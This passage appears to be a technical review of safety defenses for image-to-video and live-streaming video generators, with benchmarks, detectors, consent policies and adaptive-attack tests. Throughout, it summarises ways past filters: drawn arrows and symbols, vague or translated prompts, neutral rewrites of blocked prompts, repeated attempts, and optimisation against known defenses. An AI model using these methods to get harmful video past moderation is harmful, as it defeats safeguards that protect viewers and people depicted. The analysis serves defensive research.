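In the image-to-video version of Wan, the picture becomes the first frame of an otherwise blank clip. The encoder compresses this clip into a latent of the same shape as the noisy latent. A mask marks which frame to keep and which frames to generate. At each position in the latent, the network receives 36 numbers: 16 from the noisy latent, 16 from the clip's latent and 4 from the mask. It receives the picture at every denoising step, so the picture influences the whole run. A separate image encoder also turns the picture into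 vectors that enter the network through cross-attention, alongside the words of the prompt.

The input image mostly determines who and what is in the scene, and the text determines what happens next. Some generators also accept a last frame and fill in the motion between the two images.

Defenses developed for text prompts can do worse when the input includes an image. At its strictest setting, Latent Variable Defense missed most of the unsafe videos that AnimateDiff made from images. REINS reduced visual quality mainly in image-to-video generation.

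### Why separate filters fail

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that shows a pair of hands next to a knife. The resulting video shows cooking if the text asks for the hands to chop vegetables, but self-harm if it asks for them to stab their owner. An image filter receives the same picture both times, so it must pass both requests or block both. A text filter could catch the self-harm request because its wording is explicit.

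Separate image and text filters can miss a request that is harmful only in combination. Suppose one picture shows a woman holding a cup of bleach, another shows her holding a cup of tea, and the instruction is either "she drinks it" or "she pours it away." Only drinking the bleach is harmful. The image filter must accept the bleach picture so that users can show her pouring the bleach away, and the text filter must accept "she drinks it" so that they can show her drinking the tea. The two filters will then also allow a video of her drinking bleach, however accurate they are. Blocking only that video requires a check that judges the picture and the text together.

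*SafeGen-Bench* contains 392 pairs of pictures and prompts in ten categories. Ma, Liu and colleagues searched image and video collections for suitable starting frames, had a language model write the prompts, and then reviewed the pairs by hand. Harms such as violence and discrimination usually involve two people, so for these they also cut people out of separate photos and placed them on a shared background.

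In the tests, Llama Guard screened the text and LlavaGuard screened the images. Both did best on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt often names the harm. In the other seven categories, which include violence, misinformation and animal cruelty, the filters failed 80% of the time. Even on self-harm, Llama Guard caught only 35% of the prompts, and it caught none of the misinformation prompts.

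Translating the self-harm prompts into Chinese cut the text filter's detection rate from 35% to 9%. On the generator CogVideoX, the translation lowered the average harm score from 70.8 to 32.0, probably because the model interpreted the Chinese prompts less accurately. On Open-Sora-Plan, the score stayed about the same, so translation let attackers evade the filter more often without making the videos less harmful.

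The five generators in the test date from 2023 and 2024, so their harm scores are weak evidence about current generators. The benchmark also has no matching set of harmless pairs, such as the hands and knife with a recipe, so it can't test whether a joint check would avoid the over-blocking that a stricter image filter would cause.

### ConceptGuard: one score for both inputs

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, built a detector that scores the picture and the prompt together. CLIP turns each into a vector. A small network updates each vector using the other, then weights and merges them:

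$$h=W\,\big[\,\omega_{\text{img}}\,h_{\text{img}}\,;\;\omega_{\text{txt}}\,h_{\text{txt}}\,\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{img}}$ and $h_{\text{txt}}$ are the updated vectors, and $W$ is a learned matrix that combines them. The weights $\omega_{\text{img}}$ and $\omega_{\text{txt}}$ sum to 1 and depend on the request. If a picture shows a shooting and the text asks for a slow zoom, the network can give the picture more weight. The detector compares the result with 200 unsafe concepts, such as "shooting" and "bribery," and the system intervenes if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

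The intervention first uses an image editor to remove the best-matching concept from the picture. It then edits the text embedding much as SAFREE does, but with 15 concepts chosen for the particular request. The system calculates how much of each token's vector remains after removing the unsafe directions, and changes a token if this remainder is more than 2% below the average for the others. For example, it changes "gunfire" if that token's remainder is 0.90 and the others average 1.00. The embedding edit applies only during the first 13 denoising steps.

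The table gives the detector's accuracy on three kinds of request. The test also included safe pairs, so the figures reflect both misses and false alarms.

| Detector | Both inputs unsafe (%) | Only text unsafe (%) | Only picture unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 99.4 | 99.1 | 94.4 |
| Separate text and image filters | 99.2 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.9 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.3 | 95.7 | 63.7 |

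ConceptGuard's advantage over separate filters comes entirely from unsafe pictures. The image filter in that comparison was a simple CLIP similarity score, and a better one might remove much of the advantage. Unlike the cup of bleach example, every unsafe pair in the test contains at least one input that is unsafe by itself. The test is therefore weak evidence that ConceptGuard recognizes harm that comes only from combining safe inputs.

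The safe examples were also easy to tell from violent ones, because a language model had made them by rewriting the harmful prompts into "very positive, wholesome" scenes. A butcher at work or a stage fight would be much harder to distinguish from violence.

Ma, Cai and colleagues also generated videos from 100 unsafe requests with CogVideoX. Without a defense, 90% were harmful. This fell to 80% with SAFREE, which changes only the text, to 62% when only the picture was edited, and to 10% with the full system. But suppressing randomly chosen concepts from a single category, often the wrong one, also reduced it to between 60% and 68%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disrupting the request rather than finding the right concept. The comparison did not measure how much of the legitimate scene survived.

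*Multi2AV-Safety* reports that existing guardrails still have difficulty with harm that emerges only when inputs are combined, and trains a guard to detect it. The guard learns to score a request higher than any of its parts if the parts are harmful only together. For the bleach request, the picture and the text might each score 0.1 and the pair 0.9. The guard also learns not to lower its score much when harmless material surrounds one harmful input. Finally, training discourages higher scores for safe inputs that remain safe together, which should limit over-blocking.

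### Instructions drawn on the picture

Many generators also follow marks on a picture. An arrow from a fist to another person's face can produce a punch, even if the text asks only for the video to follow the arrow. The benchmark in *VPA-Guard* has 367 attacks with such marks:

- 119 use arrows or paths to direct movement.
- 106 use emojis or other symbols.
- 64 use lines that set a person's pose.
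- 41 use rough sketches for the model to turn into a realistic scene.
- 37 use marks that direct the camera, such as a zoom box.

Another 85 attacks use two pictures, one from before a harmful event and one from after it, so the generator has to fill in the event.

The researchers paired these pictures with vague text, and the attack success rate reached 100% on Wan 2.7. In a smaller test, they rewrote the text to name the harm or only hint at it. Averaged over five generators, 30.7% of attacks succeeded when the text named the harm and 50.0% when it hinted. Vague wording therefore seems to be an important part of the attack.

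The 100% figure doesn't mean that every Wan video was harmful. An automated judge rated each video from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical harm), and a refusal counted as 0. For the camera attacks, the average rating over all outputs was 1.588 and the success rate was 87.2%. Even if every unsuccessful attack scored 0, the successful ones averaged only

$$\frac{1.588}{0.872}\approx 1.82$$

Some "successful" attacks must therefore have produced videos rated 1, which means safe. The same calculation for all 452 attacks gives an average rating of at most 2.4, below 3, where clear policy violations start. The success rate seems mainly to measure how often the generator accepted the request. The ratings are also uncertain, since their correlation with human ratings of the videos was only 0.55.

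#### Retrieving similar attacks

VPA-Guard stores 42 example attacks, each with an explanation of how it works. For each request, it encodes the picture and text with separate encoders and retrieves the most similar examples. It adds their explanations to the user's prompt, along with an instruction to refuse if the marks and text together imply harm, but to carry out ordinary edits. The generator itself then decides whether to refuse. If a harmful video gets through and a check flags it, a vision-language model writes an explanation of the attack and adds it to the collection.

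The researchers measured over-blocking with 45 harmless requests that used the same kinds of marks.

| Generator | Attack success without defense (%) | With VPA-Guard (%) | Harmless requests refused with VPA-Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 13.3 |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6 | 61.2 | 8.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2 | 44.9 | 13.3 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8 | 42.2 | 15.6 |
| Average | 88.9 | 49.6 | 12.8 |

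The average success rate fell by 39.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 44.2% that the paper wrongly calls "absolute". About half the attacks still succeeded. A score that also reflects the severity of the harm fell by 73.4% on average, so many of the remaining videos were probably milder.

Refusing 13.3% of harmless requests would be a serious drawback for a service whose users draw arrows on pictures every day. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 6 refusals in 45 requests, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 26%. The paper also gives no refusal rate for the same requests without the defense, so some of these refusals may come from the generators' own filters.

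VPA-Guard hardly helped against camera attacks, whose success rate fell from 100% to 91.2% on Kling and rose from 67.6% to 73.5% on Veo. A zoom box looks the same whether it frames a birthday cake or someone's bathroom window, so similar examples may not reveal the intent. The instruction that VPA-Guard adds also lists camera marks among the ordinary edits that the generator should carry out.

The stored examples cover every attack format and harm category in the benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how VPA-Guard would handle an unfamiliar kind of mark. An adaptive attacker might also bypass it with a long prompt. The system limits the combined text to about 1,800 characters, and if no explanation fits, it sends the user's prompt to the generator unchanged. An operator could fix this by shortening or refusing such prompts.

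### Identity and consent

Even a better joint detector can't determine from an image and a prompt whether the person shown has consented. Suppose a woman uploads a photo of herself and asks for a video in which she gives a speech, and a stranger then uploads the same photo with the same prompt. Any classifier that uses only the image and text must classify both requests the same way, though only the first user clearly has the woman's consent. The operator needs information from outside the request, or a rule that works without it.

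**Face matching** turns a face into a vector and compares it with stored ones. It can confirm that an uploaded photo shows the account's owner, or find people who have asked for protection. It says nothing about anyone who isn't in the database. Large databases also cause false matches. If the chance of wrongly matching two strangers is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance that an ordinary face matches at least one of $N$ entries is

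$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the probability $p$ of a false match is one in a million per entry, the chance of at least one false match across 100,000 entries is about 9.5%. A stricter threshold lowers this chance but misses more real matches, for example when the face is in profile or under heavy makeup.

**Lists of public figures** let an operator block names in prompts, or faces if it adds face matching. A name filter misses a description such as "the president who took office in 2009," and it may block a private person who has the same name as an actor. It can also stop legitimate satire and history lessons. Someone has to decide who belongs on the list, and people who aren't famous get no protection. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, OpenAI continued to allow dead celebrities on Sora after tightening its rules, and users flooded the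 service with videos of historical figures.

**Verified consent** addresses the problem most directly, because the person in the video takes part in the check. Li (2026), in *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, describes one example, Chinese platforms that license faces for AI-generated dramas. People upload photos, verify their identity and sign an agreement about the kinds of content they'll appear in. Such a system blocks many legitimate videos of people who never registered, including some who would have agreed. It can also pass videos that go beyond what a person agreed to, because a general permission doesn't make clear whether every scene is allowed. Vargas (2026), in *AI dramas need actors*, warns that contracts may offer limited protection once a likeness leaves the platform.

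**A ban on uploaded photos of people** avoids having to check for consent, but also prevents people from animating their own family pictures. The detector that enforces the ban might wrongly flag a realistic painting or miss a small face in a crowd. The ban also doesn't cover likenesses that the generator can produce from a name alone.

Face blurring, as in NVIDIA's Cosmos filter, works after generation and needs no identity check. But it spoils videos of people who consented, and a person may still be recognizable from a voice, a tattoo or a uniform.

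### What OpenAI and xAI changed

OpenAI combined several of these rules in Sora 2 and then relaxed one of them. At launch in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures with photorealistic people. It also blocked text prompts for videos of public figures, and it blocked any video of a real person who hadn't opted in through a feature called cameo. People who opted in could choose who could use their likeness.

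By March 2026, users could upload photos of family and friends if they declared that the people shown had consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that these videos faced stricter content rules than those made through cameo, which the company had renamed "characters." This makes sense because a declaration is much weaker evidence of consent than permission from the person shown. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner can falsely declare consent. The content rules might stop a sexual video, but a fake confession or an embarrassing scene would be harder to recognize.

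The characters feature let people withdraw permission after they had consented, and see and delete any video that included their character, even another user's draft. They could also limit major changes to their appearance and prohibit embarrassing situations. These controls help when a person's consent depends on the scene, but that person has to check the videos, and deleting a video doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

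OpenAI applied the strictest rules to pictures of children and "young-looking persons". Age is hard to judge from a picture, so OpenAI accepted that it would also restrict some adults.

OpenAI's published test results don't show how well these rules worked. One of the six categories covers sexual content that uses a person's likeness, but none covers how often the service failed to recognize a public figure or accepted a false declaration of consent. The rules no longer apply because OpenAI has shut Sora down. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company wants to bring Sora back, so it may again have to choose between declared and verified consent.

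In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualized images. That January, the social network X announced that its Grok account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

A rule like this prohibits the edit for everyone, regardless of identity or consent, so the service only has to judge whether the photo shows a real person and whether the requested edit is revealing. Both judgments can be wrong, especially now that generated faces look real. The rule also blocks a swimwear company whose model has agreed to the edit, and it doesn't cover other humiliating changes. A sexualized picture from one company's image tool can become the conditioning image in another company's video generator, so a video service has to check uploaded pictures itself, even if the original image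 tool has strict rules.

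## Simulated live streams

Checking the finished clip is too late for a live generator, because the viewer has already seen any harmful content. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a live generator from Runway, an American video company. It produces 720p video at 24 frames per second, and users steer the scene by typing while they watch. Sessions have no preset length, so a check at the end of a session could come long after harmful content appears.

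### Video in chunks

Most video generators denoise the latent of the whole clip together, so no frame is ready before the last step. A chunk-by-chunk generator denoises a short piece, decodes it and shows it, then starts on the next. It stores attention data from earlier chunks in a cache, which keeps people and places consistent. But once the cache holds data from a harmful chunk, it pulls later chunks toward the same content, even if the prompt changes.

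*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, by Yuxin Cao, Ziqi Ding and colleagues, appeared in November 2026 and tests a defense for these generators. The main tests use Self-Forcing, a version of Wan2.1-1.3B that needs only four denoising steps per chunk. Self-Forcing makes each clip in seven chunks, the first with 9 frames and the others with 12 each, totaling 81 frames, or about five seconds.

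### Counting what the viewer saw

Attack success rate doesn't distinguish a stream that ends after half a second of gore from one that runs to the end. Cao, Ding and colleagues instead measure exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the defense stops the stream:

$$E=\sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)}h_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chunks, $\nu$ is the first harmful chunk, and $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$. The defense stops the stream at chunk $\tau$ and withholds that chunk. If it never stops the stream, $\tau=N+1$.

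Suppose a cook slices vegetables for two chunks and cuts into a hand during the third. The wound is visible in 7 frames of chunk 3 and in all 12 frames of chunks 4 to 7. Without a defense, exposure is 7 + 4 × 12 = 55 frames. If a defense stops the stream at chunk 5, the stream has already shown chunks 3 and 4, so exposure is 19 frames, or about 1.2 seconds. If the defense stops it at chunk 3, exposure is zero.

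Stopping every stream at the first chunk would also give zero exposure, so the measure means little without the share of harmless streams the defense interrupts.

### A small scorer and a video model

A video language model can judge chunks fairly accurately, but running it on every chunk takes a lot of computation, most of it on harmless video if unsafe requests are rare. The defense therefore uses a small scorer to decide which chunks the video language model inspects.

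After the last denoising step and before decoding, the scorer reads the hidden state of block 10 of 30. The scorer is a transformer with about 2.4 million parameters and takes 1.8 milliseconds to run. If the score $s_t$ is below a threshold $h$, the viewer gets the chunk immediately. Otherwise, the system decodes the chunk and holds it for about a third of a second while the video model checks it. The stream ends if the video model detects harm; otherwise, the viewer gets the chunk and the stream continues.

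The threshold comes from harmless streams. For each of $n$ calibration streams, the system records the highest score of any chunk. It then sorts these maxima and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 streams and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95, and a new harmless stream of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing the threshold. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate with a single set can be higher. For example, with a target of 1%, 3.5% of the harmless test streams crossed the threshold.

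Crossing the threshold triggers only one inspection, so the operator can set it much lower than if every crossing ended the stream. In the main tests, the researchers set it with the aim of inspecting about five frames per harmless stream.

### Results on 599 streams

The test used 374 unsafe prompts and 225 harmless ones. The unsafe prompts covered pornography, violence, disturbing imagery and harmful sequential action. About half described harmful content from the start, and the others opened with an ordinary scene.

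The researchers generated each stream in full, with no defense and no live viewers, then calculated where each defense would have stopped it. This is valid because stopping a stream doesn't change the earlier frames. The hardware was too slow for live use, since a chunk took about 1.9 seconds to generate and most chunks play for only 0.75 seconds. On a generator that kept up with playback, an inspection of a third of a second would be harder to run without a noticeable delay.

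| Defense | Harmful frames shown, average | Harmless streams interrupted (%) | Frames inspected per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image check, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9 | 11.0 |
| Image check, every frame | 9.36 | 1.3 | 80.3 |
| Video model, every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8 | 80.1 |
| Video model, random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Scorer alone | 6.61 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
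| Scorer + image check | 8.26 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Scorer + video model | 2.35 | 0.4 | 5.3 |

Using the scorer and video model together left 1.44 more harmful frames than running the video model on every chunk, but inspected only a fifteenth as much harmless video. Inspection time fell by a smaller factor, from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds per stream, because 62% of the test prompts were unsafe and unsafe streams trigger many more inspections. On a service where nearly all requests are harmless, the reduction in inspection time would be closer to fifteenfold.

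Random selection inspected about as many frames as the scorer only on harmless streams. On unsafe streams, it inspected 4.3 frames on average, while the scorer selected 21.7. The comparison is fair for a service with few unsafe requests. When random selection inspected 21.4 frames per unsafe stream, about as many as the scorer, it still left 7.69 harmful frames and had to inspect 40.3 frames per harmless stream.

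Viewers saw no harmful frames in 81% of the unsafe streams, so an average of 2.35 means the other 19% showed about 12 each, or three quarters of a second. That average was also somewhat lucky, because when the researchers retrained the same scorer with three random seeds, average exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames.

The 0.4% interruption rate comes from one interrupted stream out of 225, so the true rate could be almost 2.5%, or about 2,400 of 99,000 harmless requests. The prompts mostly described everyday scenes, so sports or medical footage could raise the rate further.

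Replacing the video model with an image check more than tripled exposure. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* proved that a check that scores frames separately can't detect harm that exists only in their order, but this limitation explains only part of the difference. On pornography that began later in the stream, the image check on every frame let through 27.96 harmful frames, while the video model let through none.

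Harmful sequential action was still the hardest category for the scorer and video model. When the action began immediately, about a quarter of the harmful frames got through (3.89 of 15.69), compared with less than 1% for pornography. An attacker can evade a simpler check, which inspects only the start of each stream, by opening with a harmless scene. When violence began later, that check let through 32.34 violent frames, compared with 3.71 for the scorer and video model.

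The researchers also tested streams of 21 chunks, about 16 seconds long. Exposure was 134.01 frames without a defense, 116.49 with random inspection, 8.78 with the scorer and 2.09 with the video model on every chunk. They conclude that tripling the length roughly triples the scorer's value. This is mostly because a longer stream contains more harm to prevent, since the share of harmful frames that got through rose slightly, from 5% to 7%. A lower threshold reduced exposure to 3.76 frames, with 19.7 inspected per harmless stream.

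The defense also worked on two other generators without retraining. On LongLive, it reduced exposure from 50.99 to 2.40 frames. But all three generators have the same Wan2.1-1.3B backbone, so it is unclear whether the scorer would work on a different architecture.

### How much depends on the judge

An automatic judge classified frames and chunks as harmful or harmless. It combined four image-based signals with a video language model and flagged a chunk if any of the five exceeded its threshold. The defense used the same video language model for its inspections, so the test may favor the defense.

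To check this, the researchers relabeled all 4,193 chunks with SafeWatch-8B, which shares no training data with the first judge. Exposure was 28.84 frames without a defense and 0.66 with one. When they adjusted SafeWatch to flag harmless chunks as often as the first judge did, the figures rose to 61.29 and 9.85. The ranking of the defenses stayed the same, but the share of harmful frames that got through ranged from 2% to 16%.

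In the human audit, 50 people rated 790 chunks, each of which was judged at least three times. The sample included 70 complete streams, for which the researchers recalculated exposure as the number of frames shown after the first chunk that people considered harmful. Exposure was 48.6 frames without a defense, 39.1 with random inspection, 3.1 with the scorer and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from a bias the models share. The evidence is weaker for harmful sequential action, because participants saw six still frames from each chunk instead of the moving video.

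### Requests that never name the harm

A text filter did better than any of these defenses in the main test. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts and none of the harmless ones, and the eight it missed produced no harmful frames. Every unsafe prompt contained an explicit request for harmful content. The results above therefore matter mainly for services without a text filter and for prompts that get past one.

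To find prompts that would pass the filter, the researchers had the filter's own model rewrite the 366 blocked prompts as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record. Within eight attempts, the filter accepted rewrites of 154 of them. These rewrites produced less harm, with 14.93 harmful frames without a defense, and the scorer and video model reduced that to 2.59. The scorer and video model removed none of the disturbing imagery that began immediately.

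The researchers also wrote 509 requests that never name a harm, and reused the 225 harmless prompts for comparison:

| Kind of request | Example | Filter blocked (%) | Harm appeared (%) | Harmful frames, without / with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied harm | A woman leaves the shower and finds no towel | 37.3 | 30.7 | 11.78 / 3.20 |
| Harmless parts, unsafe together | A butcher's shop in summer after three days without power | 8.3 | 16.7 | 5.94 / 4.13 |
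| Scene that changes | The lights in a hospital corridor go out one by one | 17.5 | 9.3 | 2.23 / 0.88 |
| Harmless request in a risky domain | An amateur boxing match | 20.8 | 23.8 | 9.68 / 4.21 |
| Everyday scene | Prompts from the main test | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.36 / 0.36 |

The filter blocked only 21.8% of the 509 requests. Harmless requests in risky domains led to harm 23.8% of the time, slightly more often than requests meant to produce it (about 20%). A prompt filter can't prevent this harm without also refusing legitimate requests, and this one already refused a fifth of them.

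Some of the content counted as harmful may be what the user wanted. The risky domains were boxing, a slaughterhouse report and a life drawing class, where blood or nudity is normal. If an operator allows such scenes, part of the 23.8% would be false alarms, and stopping those streams would be over-blocking.

The scorer was less useful on these requests. Average exposure across all 509 requests was 7.91 frames without a defense, 6.18 with random inspection and 3.26 with the scorer. Checking two frames per second with an image model reduced exposure further, to 2.08 frames, but inspected about twice as much harmless video. The researchers attribute this to unrequested harm being mostly visible in single frames, while the scorer was trained on prompts that asked for harm. After they retrained it on half of the new streams, exposure on the other half fell from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, closer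 to the 2.03 frames that remained when running the video model on every chunk.

### Changed prompts and repeated attempts

A live user can start with a harmless prompt and replace it while the stream runs. The researchers simulated this in 360 streams by replacing the prompt at the second or third chunk. In 120 of them, the new prompt was also harmless. Exposure was 10.93 frames without a defense, 9.66 with random inspection and 6.63 with the scorer. Running the video model on every chunk reduced it to 1.48 frames.

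The scorer reacts too slowly because the cache still holds the harmless opening, which makes the hidden state change later than the picture. It did worst on pornography, where 12.96 of 16.73 harmful frames got through. An operator could reduce this weakness by filtering every new prompt and using the video model to check the next few chunks.

Attackers can also resubmit the same prompt after the defense stops a stream. Each attempt may show a few harmful frames, and random noise makes every stream different. With up to four attempts per prompt, total exposure rose from 2.53 to 8.28 frames with the scorer, and from 0.91 to 2.34 frames when the video model ran on every chunk. This attacker changed nothing between attempts, so the test doesn't measure how well the defense works against someone who adapts the prompt to it.

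### Repairing a stream instead of stopping it

The researchers also tried to keep streams running after the scorer raised an alarm. The system discarded the chunk, restored the earlier cache and regenerated the chunk while steering the hidden state away from the harmful direction. The average score fell from 9.26 to −5.21, but exposure fell only from 46.25 to 40.74 frames. Steering had mostly changed the values the scorer uses, while the harmful content remained visible in the video.

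This could be a problem for any defense that steers and checks the same hidden state, and it suggests that an attacker might find prompts that score low but still produce harmful video. Also switching to a safe prompt reduced exposure to about 36 frames. Even when the system inspected every regenerated chunk before release, 25.09 harmful frames got through, far more than with stopping.

### What operators disclose

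Research on interactive video has paid little attention to safety. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) found only a few papers on making video models safer. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists user control, long interactions and fast responses as the three main technical bottlenecks. *Oneira* (2026), an interactive world model paper, encourages "appropriate safeguards" in real-world applications but leaves them to whoever deploys the model.

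Runway's *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that first checks the user's input, then sends frames to a fast moderation model while the user watches. If the model finds prohibited content, the stream stops. A review takes less than half a second on average, or up to 12 frames at 24 frames per second. In Runway's tests, borderline prompts sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped.

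That time limit applies only to harm the model recognizes. To catch harm that single frames don't show, Runway checks the whole video again before the user can download or share it, but by then the user has already watched it. McDowell gives no detection rate or rate of wrongly stopped streams.

Holding frames back until they are checked would reduce exposure to harmful content but add delay. In a test by Cao, Ding and colleagues, running the image check on every frame after release left 9.36 harmful frames. Holding each chunk until the check was done reduced that to 7.27.

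Google has been less specific about Genie, its series of models that generate explorable worlds. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that real-time generation brings new safety challenges but names no specific checks. The company opened a Genie 3 prototype to US subscribers in January 2026. According to *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), the prototype was for adults only, limited worlds to 60 seconds and left out the feature that lets users change a world with new prompts. Google presented the time limit and missing feature as limitations of an early model, but they also reduced the opportunity for mid-stream attacks. Some safeguards were evidently active, since a reporter who tried Genie for *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator* couldn't generate nudity or Disney-like worlds. The reporter couldn't generate mermaids or ice queens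 either.

Genie 4 allows changes through follow-up prompts. Google opened it to subscribers on November 18, 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*), and to developers a day later. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Google staff as saying that another model, Gemini, reviews incoming frames to verify that each step of a requested action succeeded. They describe this as a way to control the scene, not to moderate it, but since Gemini already reviews the frames, it could in principle check them for harm too.

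## Tests by attackers who know the defense

Most video defenses have been tested only on attack prompts that predate them. Those prompts may have beaten other systems, but nobody selected them for beating the defense being tested. A real attacker tries many prompts and keeps the ones that work, so testing on a fixed list usually makes a defense look stronger than it is.

Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, tested several defenses for an image generator on the same 200 sexual prompts. They then used SneakyPrompt, the automated attack that Pang and colleagues also used, to search for new wording against each defense separately. With Safe Latent Diffusion, 15.0% of the original prompts and 69.0% of the reworded ones produced harmful images. With Prompt Guard, the figures were 42.3% and 63.3%. Safe Latent Diffusion did much better than Prompt Guard on the original prompts but worse on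 the reworded ones.

VideoEraser's noise guidance works on the same principle as Safe Latent Diffusion, so a search might weaken it too.

Knowing how a defense works can make an attack much more effective. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that received manipulated images. When the images were compressed as JPEGs as a defense, the agents' accuracy was 40.0% if the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% if the attacker did.

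### Four levels of attack

Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, a principle that *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also adopts. The assumption is reasonable for video, since many defenses appear in public papers. Tests fall into four levels, depending on how far the attacker adapts:

1. Ordinary harmful requests.
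2. Attacks made against another system.
3. Repeated tries with feedback from the defended system.
4. Optimization against this particular defense, with full knowledge of how it works.

An attacker can count as having full knowledge of a defense without having its weights. In the web-agent benchmark, the adaptive attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and gets up to 10 rounds of queries. Someone who has a video model's weights can remove the defense, so the fourth level matters mainly for hosted services.

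The table places the video defenses by the strongest attack in their main published tests.

| Strongest attack | Video defenses |
|---|---|
| No attack results | Cosmos frame filter, latent probe for adult content |
| Level 1 | SafeWatch, SafeLens, ConceptGuard, optimal control |
| Level 2 | Latent Variable Defense, SAFREE, VideoEraser, REINS, SafeCA, T2VShield, TrajShield, VPA-Guard |
| Level 3, in part | Scorer and video model for live streams |
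| Level 4 | Order-aware detector |

Latent Variable Defense and REINS are at level 2 because the attack prompts used to test them came from searches against other systems. The stream defense only partly reaches level 3 because its attacker resubmitted the same prompt without learning from the refusals. The order-aware detector comes from *The Temporal Moderation Gap*.

A defense's place in the table reflects how much evidence there is, not how strong the defense is.

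### Three attacks on Dynamic Semantic Steering

The most detailed adaptive test concerns Dynamic Semantic Steering, the defense that Gong and colleagues developed for image generators. It has a trigger and a correction. The trigger compares the generator's cross-attention features with typical features of the unwanted concept and of similar harmless prompts:

$$S=\frac{s}{s+b}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity to the unwanted concept and $b$ the similarity to the harmless prompts, with negative values counted as zero. If $s=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, the score is 0.75. The correction starts only when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. It moves the features $f$ along the line from an unwanted reference $C_S$ to a harmless one $C_B$:

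$$f'=f+a\,(C_B-C_S)$$

The system calculates $a$ from a formula that balances removing the concept against preserving the image. Suppose $C_S$ is (1, 0), $C_B$ is (0, 0) and the current features are (1, 1). With $a=0.8$, the result is (0.2, 1). The first number moves most of the way to the harmless reference, but the second doesn't change, because $C_S$ and $C_B$ differ only in the first. If the second number also carries part of the unwanted content, that part remains.

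Gong and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the trigger, its threshold and the correction rule. The attacker could optimize prompts but not change the system. One attack targeted the trigger, another the correction and a third both. The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the concept. For comparison, it includes UDA, an existing attack that also searches against the defended model but doesn't specifically target the trigger or correction.

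| Concept | Ordinary prompts | UDA | Attack on trigger | Attack on correction | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.0 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 |
| Weapons | 19.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 43.5 | 38.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 25.5 |

All three attacks increased leakage compared with ordinary prompts. Without the defense, the same attack prompts produced the concept 93.5% to 100% of the time, so the defense still prevented more than half of the unwanted images against each attack.

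Detailed knowledge of the defense helped attackers only a little. The attack on the correction beat UDA by only 4.5 to 6 percentage points, and the attack on the trigger did worse than UDA on two of the three concepts. Most of the increase came simply from searching against the defended model. An outside attacker who gets enough feedback may therefore do almost as well as an informed one, although UDA searches more efficiently than someone could by typing prompts into a website.

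The worst case is probably worse than these results. An attack on both parts should do at least as well as an attack on one, because the attacker can always ignore the other part. But for sexual content and weapons, it did worse than the attack on the correction alone. All three attacks had the same budget, so the combined search probably stopped before it found the best prompts.

Dynamic Semantic Steering adapts its harmless reference to each prompt. When Gong and colleagues used one fixed reference instead, average leakage under the attack on the correction rose from 29.0% to 83.2%. REINS, the method of Kundu and colleagues, moves every video in one fixed direction, so it may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. A test on video would be needed to confirm this.

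### Adaptive tests that are too easy

A low success rate in an adaptive test can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak. *SafeGuider* (2025) presents an image-generator defense that recognizes unsafe prompts from their embeddings. In its own test, an attacker with full knowledge of the defense succeeded at most 1.84% of the time. Gong and colleagues ran three existing automated attacks against the same defense and measured success rates of 11.5%, 26.5% and 36.3% for nudity and other sexual content. The two tests used different judges, which may explain part of the gap, but the original test likely missed stronger attacks.

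The adaptive test in *AEGIS* (2026) has a clearer problem, because its attack wasn't optimized to produce harmful images. The defense steers a small share of an image generator's attention heads, the parallel units within its attention layers. The attacker had full access and optimized the embeddings of a few words, but only to avoid the defense's trigger and stay close to the original prompt. The attack's success rate stayed near zero. As the attack put more weight on avoiding the trigger, the prompts moved further from the original request, so they may have lost their harmful meaning. A stronger attack would also have optimized for harmful output.

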